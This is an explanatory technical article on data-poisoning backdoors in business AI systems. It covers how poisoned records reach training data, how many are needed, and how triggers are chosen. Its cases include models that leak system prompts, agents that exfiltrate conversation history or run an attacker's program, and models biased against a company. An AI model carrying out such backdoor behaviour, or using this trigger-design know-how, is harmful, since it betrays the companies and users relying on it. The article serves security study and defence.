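# Data-poisoning backdoors that leak confidential information or mislead business decision systems

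## What a data-poisoning backdoor is and where it sits in a business decision system

A data-poisoning backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns from altered data. The model behaves normally unless its input meets a certain condition, called the trigger, in which case it does what an attacker chose in advance. For example, an insurer might use a fraud model to screen claims. An attacker could slip records into the model's training data that share a particular combination of details, such as a type of vehicle, a type of policy and a certain delay in reporting, and are all marked as honest. The model then classifies any claim with that combination as honest, however suspicious the rest of it looks. It still flags suspicious claims about as well as it did last year, so the staff who check its accuracy find nothing wrong.

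Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for the German insurer Debeka, warn in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* that such a backdoor would open the way to large-scale insurance fraud. In their experiments, backdoors were easy to implant in models that predict the size of a customer's claims but mostly failed in models that detect fraud, so the fraud case illustrates the idea rather than a typical result.

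The idea comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that passed ordinary accuracy tests but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. Later that year, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor in a face-recognition system by poisoning only its training data.

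### From incoming records to a business action

A decision pipeline runs from incoming records through a model's output to a business action, including any human review along the way. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, explains that anyone who can change a model's data can change its decision logic, because the model learns that logic from the data. The guide divides an AI system's life into six stages and lists maliciously modified data as a risk in every stage except initial planning.

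Claims for the fraud model come from customers, brokers and local branches. Developers clean the records, attach the outcomes of past investigations, train the model and test it on records they held back. Once in use, the model scores each new claim. Claims above a threshold go to an investigator, and the insurer pays the rest. The backdoor gives a fraudulent claim a low score, so the insurer pays it and the investigators who review flagged claims never see it.

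A language model makes the chain longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the usual arrangement in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A company selects a model that another firm has trained on internet text. It may then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller, task-specific dataset. It writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's messages. Often it adds retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step that puts relevant documents into the model's context, which is all the material the model reads to produce an answer. Some companies also build an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. Each addition gives the model access to more confidential material.

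| Point in the pipeline | What the insurer does | Confidential data within the model's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers past claims, case notes and outside datasets | None yet, though all of it may go into training |
| Training and fine-tuning | Fits the model to the records | Customer records and case notes, parts of which the model may retain |
| Deployment | Writes the system prompt and connects data sources | Internal rules, such as the criteria for referring a claim |
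| Use | Feeds in a claim, a conversation and retrieved documents | The claim, policy files, database records, earlier messages |
| Output and action | Pays, refuses, refers, or sends a message | Nothing new, but replies, emails and tool calls are a way out for everything above |

A language model can leak a document more easily than a model that scores claims, because its text output can include anything in its context, while the scoring model returns only one number at a time.

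### The formal definition

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, give a definition that covers both kinds of model. Let $D_{\text{clean}}$ be a set of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ the right answer. The attacker takes some of the inputs, applies a function $T$ that puts the trigger in place, and pairs each result with a chosen answer $y_{\text{target}}$. These pairs form $D_{\text{poison}}$. The model owner trains on the union of the two sets:

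$$D_{\text{train}} = D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}$$

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{|D_{\text{train}}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{train}}} L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the loss $L$ measures how far an output lies from the answer in the data. The attack has worked if the finished model meets two conditions on inputs that it did not meet in training:

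$$f_{\theta^*}(x) \approx y \quad \text{for clean inputs}$$

$$f_{\theta^*}(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \quad \text{for triggered inputs}$$

The minimisation is the same one that the owner would have run anyway. The attacker has changed only the set over which it runs.

In business systems, it matters that an input can contain the trigger without the attacker inserting anything. Gu and colleagues defined the trigger as a yes-or-no property of the input, and a genuine claim can have the right combination of details by chance. Wen and colleagues used the input's length as the trigger, with no change to its wording. It also matters that the target output can vary. In one of Wen and colleagues' attacks, the model repeats whatever system prompt it currently has, including prompts that never appeared in the training data.

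The poison rate measures how much of the training data is poisoned, and studies calculate it in two ways. Wen and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the size of the whole training set. *CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in models that work on tables, divides it by the number of clean examples. With 100 poisoned and 900 clean records, the rate is 10% by the first method and about 11% by the second. The difference is negligible at very low rates.

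Ordinary training can produce such a rule because the rule fits both the poisoned records and the clean ones. A model trained on the insurer's poisoned data could ignore the suspicious combination and assess every claim on the usual evidence, but it would get the poisoned records wrong. A model that cleared every claim would fit the poisoned records but miss all the real fraud in the clean data. The backdoored model uses the usual evidence except when the combination is present, and then clears the claim. It has the lowest average loss of the three, so minimising the loss pushes training towards it.

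Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that backdoor attacks rest on an unstated assumption that the model is flexible enough to learn both the real task and the backdoor. Kühlem and colleagues found partial support for this when they varied the size of their models. Among models built from many small decision trees, the simpler ones resisted the claim-amount attack better, and a very complex fraud model was far easier to influence than its smaller versions. The differences were small or absent for neural networks.

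Nothing in the procedure marks a record as malicious, so *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) treats the trigger as another feature of the data, like the customer's age or the price of the car. Honest data contain rules of the same form as a backdoor. For example, claims through one repair shop may almost always be genuine. NIST concludes from this work that, without some further assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring pattern.

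By this argument, training pushes the model toward the rule, but the model may not learn it. A handful of records has little effect on an average over thousands, and real training only approximates the minimum. Kühlem and colleagues added up to 1,000 records to the 12,335 in their fraud training set, but most of their patterns still did not carry over reliably to varied claims.

### Measuring a backdoor

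Two numbers measure the two conditions in the definition. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. Suppose the insurer could test three versions of its fraud model on 1,000 ordinary claims and 200 fraudulent claims that carry the trigger. The figures are invented for illustration.

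| Training data | Correct on ordinary claims | Clean accuracy | Triggered frauds that pass | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 880 of 1,000 | 88.0% | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| Clean plus backdoor records | 878 of 1,000 | 87.8% | 196 of 200 | 98% |
| Many random wrong labels | 610 of 1,000 | 61.0% | 90 of 200 | 45% |

An owner who looks only at clean accuracy would reject the model trained with random wrong labels but could not tell the other two apart. The clean model's success rate is above zero because it misses some fraud even without poisoning, so a reported success rate is most informative when the study also gives the rate for an unpoisoned model.

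Experiments have reached values like those in the middle row. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models to answer simple factual questions correctly but agree with the user's wrong suggestion when a trigger phrase was present. A working backdoor had a success rate near 100%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 88%.

Some tasks need other measures. A model that predicts an amount has no right or wrong label, so Kühlem and colleagues tracked the median prediction for 20 test records that shared the pattern, and used the mean squared error on ordinary records instead of clean accuracy. A leak succeeds when the secret appears in the output, and the reported success rate will be lower if only the exact text counts than if a fragment is enough.

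### Disclosure and wrong output

A backdoor can harm a company by making the model disclose confidential information or return a wrong score, approval or piece of advice. Security specialists call the first a breach of confidentiality and the second a breach of integrity.

Wrong output is the older concern. If an insurer lets a model price its contracts, a backdoor could make the model set some premiums far below the risk. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes a similar attack on a medical model that reads clinical notes to support decisions. The model classifies patients correctly unless the trigger is present, in which case it puts them in a class the attacker chose. Lyu also steered the model's attention weights during training, which takes more control than a data supplier would have.

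For models that only predict, NIST lists backdoor poisoning under integrity rather than privacy, which fits a system that outputs only a score. Language models can also be backdoored to leak information. Wen and colleagues produced models that output their system prompt, and others that emit tool calls designed to send conversation history to an outsider.

A company's options for dealing with disclosure depend on where the secret is. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) distinguish the confidentiality of training data from that of data users supply at run time. They argue that hiding training data from a model's users conflicts with making the model useful. They advise keeping private data out of training, or letting only authorised people see the outputs of a model trained on it. For run-time data, they see a more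 direct remedy in setting a requirement that the final output must meet.

### Neighbouring attacks

Triggerless poisoning also works through the training data, but it causes errors on chosen cases, on a group or on all inputs without a planted trigger. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a firm that floods a company with spam containing a competitor's name until the company's spam filter discards the competitor's genuine emails. Errors on all inputs tend to show up in routine accuracy figures. The distinction from backdoors is less clear in tables of business records, as Kühlem and colleagues concede, because the trigger consists of ordinary values such as a city or an occupation, and everyone with those values is also a group.

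Prompt injection works without any change to the model's training. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and a language model follows them when it reads the text. According to NIST, this is possible because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. The effect ends when the document is removed, whereas a backdoor stays in the model's weights even after someone deletes the poisoned records. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) similarly separates an injection phase, which compromises the model, from a later activation phase, which exploits it. However, the term "backdoor" is not used uniformly, and the same study also counts attackers who control only run-time inputs as backdoor adversaries. The term "data poisoning" also covers false documents that a model merely reads, which create no backdoor unless the model has learned a rule.

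An attacker can also produce the same behaviour as a data-poisoning backdoor by changing a model's weights directly. *CatBack* distinguishes poisoned data from altered training code and from parameters that an attacker changes after training. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) examines an extreme form, in which a general-purpose language model writes the weight changes from a plain-language request, with no poisoned data and no further training. Changing the weights directly requires access to the model file, which a data supplier does not have.

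*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, holds that backdoors made by editing a model's weights last longer than those made by poisoning its training data, which later fine-tuning easily overwrites. This doesn't always hold. Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in a detector of American traffic signs, mainly by poisoning its training data. After they retrained the detector on Swedish signs, the old trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

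### Who plants the backdoor and who sets it off

Wen and colleagues distinguish the data provider, the model owner and the user. The data provider is the attacker, who can add a small number of training examples but cannot change the weights, the training settings or the deployment. The model owner trains and deploys the model without knowing about the backdoor, and the user works with the finished system. Gu and colleagues had assumed a stronger attacker, an outside contractor whom the owner pays to train the model and who can change anything as long as the result passes the owner's test.

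Sometimes the attacker or an accomplice supplies the trigger. For example, a fraudster files a claim with the right combination of details, or someone with access to a company's chatbot sends it an input that meets the trigger condition. This matches NIST's taxonomy, in which backdoor poisoning of a predictive model usually requires control over both the training data and the later inputs. According to the taxonomy, an attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing the source code or the model's parameters.

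In the other situation, an innocent user sets off the backdoor. Wen and colleagues demonstrate this with a trigger based on conversation length. When an ordinary conversation crosses the threshold, the model issues a tool call that sends private context to the attacker. In the insurance case, Kühlem and colleagues suggest that a broker might poison the data so that certain customers get cheaper premiums, which would raise the broker's sales and bonus. Those customers would set off the backdoor just by filling in the form truthfully.

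An attacker who relies on innocent users to trigger the backdoor has less control over when it fires, and also needs a way to receive the leaked data. Wen and colleagues present their attack as a proof of concept, not a dependable way to steal data. If a person must approve every tool call, leaking data through those calls is harder, although the model may still print the confidential text in its reply.

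## How altered data reaches a company's model, and how little is needed

A company's model learns from data that other people wrote, sold, labelled or typed in, and any of them could alter it. Cleaning steps before training can destroy the poison by accident. The table lists the main routes, starting with the one furthest from the company.

| Route | What the attacker must control | What could destroy the poison |
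|---|---|---|
| Public web text used in pretraining | Some text on pages that a crawler collects | Text extraction, quality filters, automatic rewriting |
| Bought or crowdsourced fine-tuning data | Some of the examples | Review by hand |
| Downloaded models and adapters | The model file, or data that went into it | Further training on clean data, sometimes |
| Outsourced labelling | The labels on some records | A second, independent labeller |
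| Records from a branch, broker or customer | The values in some fields, and often the outcome too | Dropped columns, grouped values, checks on outcomes |
| Periodic retraining on live data | A supply of cases that the current system accepts | Random audits, removal of old records |

### Public web text

The maker of a language model first pretrains it, or trains it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text, mostly from the web. Anyone can publish on the web, so the attacker's main difficulty is getting the text into that collection without the model maker removing it during cleaning.

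Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many poisoned comments would survive. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the attack on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. About 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned had comments. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for format, language and quality then passed 5.5% of the pages that were left. For a randomly chosen page, the chance that a planted comment reaches the training data is therefore

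$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final collection would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Their estimate relies on one openly published cleaning process, and it may be too high because they could not see the sites' own protection against spam.

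Some cleaning steps removed much more poison than others. Removing duplicate documents had no effect, presumably because the same comment appears on a different page each time. Poisoned advertisements failed because their text never reached the extracted page. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison meant to produce gibberish or make a model repeat its instructions, but preserved about two thirds of the slanted claims about companies and products. Rewriting would therefore protect better against leaks than against bad advice.

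Attackers can also target well-known sources. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by making edits just before its regular snapshots. That would have been about 0.27% of the training data of OLMo, an open language model. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a newer collection that Graf and colleagues examined, so this route may now matter less. Some image datasets are lists of links, and an attacker can buy expired web addresses on the list and put new pictures there. Poisoning 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images this way would cost about $60, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

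### Data, models and labels from suppliers

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and to poison one, an attacker needs to be a seller, contractor or volunteer who contributes examples. Zhang and colleagues regard this as less practical than poisoning the web because developers often check fine-tuning data by hand. A company that buys a dataset and trains on it without checking it loses that protection.

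A downloaded model may have been poisoned before the company obtained it, in which case the company's own data filters come too late. The same applies to an adapter, a small file of extra weights that specialises an existing model. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists datasets and model components among the reusable parts that can carry malicious content into a system. Further training may weaken a backdoor, but the backdoor can survive, as one did in the traffic-sign detector that Gu and colleagues retrained on Swedish signs.

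A labelling contractor controls the labels but usually not the records. To plant a backdoor, the contractor has to find enough records that already share a suitable pattern and mislabel them. A second labeller working independently would disagree on those records, which could expose the pattern.

Labellers often choose the better of two answers from a language model, and training then moves the model towards the preferred answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of these pairs favoured the attacker's answer. The attack success rate was only 30% for a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 7% for a different model with 7 billion. Both models had learned to favour the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts.

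### The company's own records

Customers and brokers choose many of the values in a company's records, as in Kühlem and colleagues' insurance scenario, but they rarely control the outcome that the company adds later. A customer who wants the fraud model to treat a suspicious pattern as honest must get several claims with that pattern through investigation, or find an employee who will record the wrong result. A branch employee who enters both the claim and its outcome can do this alone.

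Routine data preparation can stop this attack. Suppose the trigger combines a vehicle type with a reporting delay. If the developers drop the delay column, or group rare vehicle types as "other", the combination never reaches the model. The attacker usually can't know which columns the developers will keep. However, developers keep the columns that help predict fraud, so a trigger made from those is likely to reach the model.

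Periodic retraining gives the attacker repeated chances to add altered data, and the company may even mislabel that data itself. If the insurer treats every claim it paid without investigation as honest, the frauds that the model missed enter the next training set labelled as honest. Investigating a random sample of low-scoring claims would catch some of these errors. Old records eventually drop out of the training data, so the attacker may have to keep supplying new ones. Companies that train agents on logs of the agents' past work face a similar risk from the websites and tools that those agents used.

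### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small, nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough for one simple backdoor (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had previously described the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

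The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with an extract of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The team trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings.

The team tested each model on 300 new pieces of text, with and without the trigger. They measured the perplexity of what the model wrote, which is roughly the inverse of the probability of an average token, so gibberish has high perplexity. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

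The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 1,680 each. The table compares them with the number of 1,680-token documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of all training tokens, the rate Zhang and colleagues used.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
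| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, the attacker's work doesn't grow with the training set, as it would if the attack needed a fixed percentage. Larger training sets then don't protect larger models, and they give the attacker more places to hide the poison and the defender more text to check.

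The count is probably fixed because the clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean data. They found the same pattern when they continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share of its training examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

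The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. When they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most. A company therefore can't count on diluting a poisoned dataset with a large amount of its own clean data.

Damage to a model's general quality follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied models trained on randomly corrupted text, with no trigger. They found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, depends on the share of corrupted tokens, $\varepsilon$, roughly as

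$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ vary with the size of the model and the length of training. In the simplest theoretical case $a$ is 2, so a tenfold cut in the share reduces the damage a hundredfold. In their real models $a$ was not a whole number, but the damage still shrank with the share. As a training set grows, 250 documents should thus do less and less harm to general quality, while the backdoor may still work.

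Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without training the model further for a particular task. In an appendix, they report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, though they did not test a realistic version of the whole process. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that their study does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data.

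Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting altered pages into the training data, not the exact number of them. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make it longer.

### From gibberish to leaks

Zhang and colleagues had already used much more poisoned data to create a prompt-leaking backdoor during pretraining. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In one version, 0.1% of all tokens came from invented chats in which the assistant repeated the user's prompt after a trigger. They then did ordinary post-training on clean data.

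They measured the leak by comparing the prompt $p$ with the model's output $g$:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } p \text{ and } g}{\text{length of } p}$$

The numerator counts tokens that appear in both texts in the same order, even if other tokens come between them. A score of 1 means the whole prompt leaked. The team also recorded the best score from ten attempts, since an attacker can usually try more than once.

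The backdoor survived post-training. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did in response to a carefully written request for the prompt. The smallest poisoned model leaked slightly less than its clean counterpart. Larger models leaked more, perhaps because they copy long text more accurately. The test prompts were ordinary instructions with no real secrets, but a model that repeats its whole context would also repeat any confidential document in it.

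The experiment does not show how little poisoned data a leak requires. Zhang and colleagues tried lower rates only for the gibberish attack, which still worked when 0.001% of all tokens were poisoned. They expected the leak examples to pass most filters because the examples were in normal English. However, the rewriting step that Graf and colleagues tested removed this kind of poison.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) gives some idea of how much harder it is to implant a complex behaviour. The researchers trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agents download and run the attacker's program, which could then copy files or do anything else the agents' permissions allowed.

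Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of all tokens and used a trigger that can occur naturally in file names. The attack success rate was 92.7% for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest, where a success meant that the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt. With a rare phrase as the trigger, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Documents that stated the hidden rule in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation chats, so a filter that looks for chat transcripts would miss the more effective documents.

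Hu and colleagues also cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of all tokens, using the rare phrase. The command then appeared for 1.4% of prompts. These documents were short and totaled about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250-document study. A similar amount of poisoned text reliably produced gibberish in the 250-document study but only occasionally produced the harmful command in Hu and colleagues' study. The clean training that followed the poisoning in their study may explain some of the difference, and the 1.4% comes from a single run.

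Larger models can retain less of the poison than smaller ones. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company over its competitor, without any trigger, by inserting slanted comments that made up 0.1% of all tokens. Before post-training, their largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After post-training, the gap was 2.6 points for the largest model and 7.4 for the smallest. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their triggered command, so the effect of size seems to depend on the behaviour and the training.

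### Poison that never shows the target behaviour

In all of these experiments, someone who searched the training text could in principle find the behaviour written out. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can also be taught to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appears in the training data.

Their method uses the gradient, which tells training how to adjust each weight. They first calculated the gradient that the secret pair would have produced. Then they searched for other text whose gradient pointed in nearly the same direction, by maximising

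$$\cos\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{secret}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{poison}}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and each $L$ is the loss on the text named. Training on the substitute text therefore changes the weights much as training on the secret pair would have done.

Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. Their method worked on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005% of training tokens poisoned. For the largest model, the chance of a false match was below $10^{-55}$. But the secret responses were at most ten tokens long, and the test only checked whether each token was among the model's most likely choices, so the results don't show that the method could make a model disclose documents.

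The attack also requires knowing the model's general design and how it splits text into tokens, and training a similar model to create the poisoned text. That text reads like nonsense, and a standard quality filter rejected every poisoned sample, though a search for the secret itself would have found nothing.

### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-known real cases involve systems that learned from their users. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of launch after users got it to post racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, though some messages came from a feature that repeated what users typed. Google reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's spam filter by marking spam as legitimate mail. Both cases were closer to poisoning without a trigger than to a backdoor.

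Other cases are harder to interpret. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda. Some of those chatbots search the web when they answer, so the claims may have come from pages they had just retrieved rather than from their training.

In the pretraining experiments, Graf and colleagues simulated their comments, and the other teams added poison directly to their own training data. None of them reports an outsider's data causing a company's deployed model to leak secrets. Truong-Le and colleagues identified 284 distinct attacks on agents in sources up to July 2026, but their count combines research papers with incident reports, so it does not show how often such attacks happen. A backdoor that rarely activates would be hard to notice, and a company that found one might not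 announce it, so a lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

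## What can serve as a trigger

How often a backdoor activates, and who notices, depends largely on its trigger. An attacker wants a trigger that works every time, never activates the backdoor by accident and looks ordinary to anyone who reads the data, but these aims conflict. The criteria in *BadNL* (2020), an early study of backdoors in language models, call for a trigger that seldom occurs in clean data, which favours unusual words, but they also discourage rare words because people spot them.

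The table orders the main kinds from the most visible to the least, with the insurer's systems as the example.

| Trigger | Example | When it fires by accident | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | A meaningless string in a claim description | Almost never | The string looks odd |
| Ordinary phrase or name | A common first name | When an innocent customer uses it, or sometimes part of it | Complaints from the people affected |
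| Topic or style | Any question about one repair chain | Whenever someone raises the topic | Tests that cover the topic |
| Situation | Signs that another program will use the answer | Throughout that kind of deployment | The same task in different settings |
| Input length | A conversation that passes a certain length | Depends on how long ordinary inputs are | The same request at different lengths |

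In a table of records, the trigger is usually a combination of ordinary field values, like the vehicle type and reporting delay in the fraud example.

### Rare tokens

A model easily learns a rare token as a trigger because hardly any clean examples pair it with a different output. Almost all language models are transformers, which use attention weights to determine how much each token contributes to the processing of the others. Lyu observed that when a trigger word appeared in the input of a backdoored transformer, some of these weights shifted to it from the words that carried the meaning.

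The weakness of a rare token is that software can find it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, worked out what happens to a text $T$ of $m$ words when someone deletes the word $w_j$. For a simple language model based on pairs of neighbouring words, the perplexity of the shortened text $\hat{T}$ has an upper limit:

$$\text{PPL}(\hat{T}) \le C\left[\frac{\text{TF}(w_j)}{p(w_{j-1}, w_{j+1})}\right]^{\frac{1}{m-1}} \text{PPL}(T)^{\frac{m}{m-1}}$$

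Here $\text{TF}(w_j)$ is the word's frequency in the language model's training text, $p$ is the probability that its two neighbours appear side by side, and $C$ is close to 1. A planted rare word has a very low frequency and usually splits a normal phrase, so the bracketed term is small and the perplexity drops sharply when the word is deleted. In a test on film reviews, deleting the trigger always gave a perplexity in the lowest tenth. A company could run the same check on its training data or on live inputs.

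A more common trigger word looks less suspicious but activates the backdoor by accident more often. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports how many exchanges in three chat collections contained various words. The table uses the figures for one of these collections, WildChat, and assumes that the word alone would activate the backdoor.

| Word | Share of exchanges | Accidental activations per 10,000 exchanges |
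|---|---|---|
| explain | 5.3% | 527 |
| inflation | 0.25% | 25 |
| penguin | 0.09% | 9 |
| isthmus | 0.004% | fewer than 1 |

These figures are averages over general conversation. The word "inflation" would come up far more often in conversations with a bank's chatbot, so an attacker needs some idea of what a company's customers talk about.

The trigger word can come from the model's answer instead of the user's message. Zhang, Guan and colleagues asked an innocuous question to get the model to use a fairly uncommon word. When it did, the word stayed in the conversation history and set off the backdoor at the next question. A filter that checks only the user's messages would miss the trigger, but the attack is less dependable because the models used the word in only 22% to 65% of attempts.

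### Ordinary phrases and names

A sentence made of common words can pass a perplexity check, but parts of it may also set off the backdoor. Yang and colleagues used a sentence about a trip to the cinema as the trigger in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The full sentence set off the backdoor 96% of the time. Two shorter versions, of the kind real reviewers write, set it off 94% and 93% of the time, and a third did so 40% of the time. A model without the backdoor made the same errors on 6% to 7% of the reviews. If enough honest reviewers got wrong results, they could expose the backdoor.

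An attacker can narrow the trigger by adding training examples that pair only a fragment of it with the correct answer, or by requiring several words at once. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) builds triggers from the technical vocabulary of particular groups of users, such as people who care for dementia patients. The backdoor activates only if a query contains every keyword in the set, in any order. The paper reports that longer sets cause fewer accidental activations and make the backdoor work more reliably, and that the queries still look natural. Meaningful words also let the attacker target the people whose data are worth stealing, which a random string can't do unless someone inserts it into their messages.

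A common first name can also serve as a trigger, and clean data may then help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 600 requests to name a bird. Every request gave the same first name for the user, and every answer was a 19th-century bird name that has since gone out of use. When the researchers asked unrelated questions under that first name, only 8.1% of the answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. After they added 20,000 clean examples, in which users with other names got current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for the trigger name and stayed low for other names.

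With the poisoned examples alone, the model could link the old-fashioned answers either to the first name or to the task of naming birds, and the task is the more prominent feature. The clean examples pair the same task with modern answers, so only the first name can explain the difference. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that carries over to other questions with the trigger is

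$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With $a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$ and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. In an experiment of that size, the model answered in German, the poisoned behaviour, at rates of 0% and 72%. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the similarity between these figures doesn't confirm the theory.

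The finding goes further than the 250-document study, in which extra clean data only failed to protect the model. A company might test a bought dataset by training a model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding its own similar records. In the bird experiment, unrelated clean data did not create the backdoor. The language-model tests covered only two small models, and one learned the German backdoor from poisoned examples alone when it had enough of them.

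### Topics and styles

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) distinguishes syntactic triggers, which are particular tokens, from semantic triggers, which depend on what the input means. An attacker can make a company the trigger by collecting questions about it, instructing a capable model to answer them negatively, and leaving that instruction out of the training examples. A model fine-tuned on these examples gives negative answers about the company however the user words the question.

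In more than 1,000 evaluations, semantic triggers generally produced negative bias more effectively than syntactic ones, and neither type easily produced positive bias. In this study, the attacker built the model and could poison any share of the data, so an attacker who supplies only a few records may be less successful.

When the trigger is a topic, everyone who asks about that topic sets off the backdoor. This is useful for misleading many customers about a product, but a topic is a poor trigger for a leak the attacker wants to keep secret, because a tester who happens to raise the topic will see the leak too.

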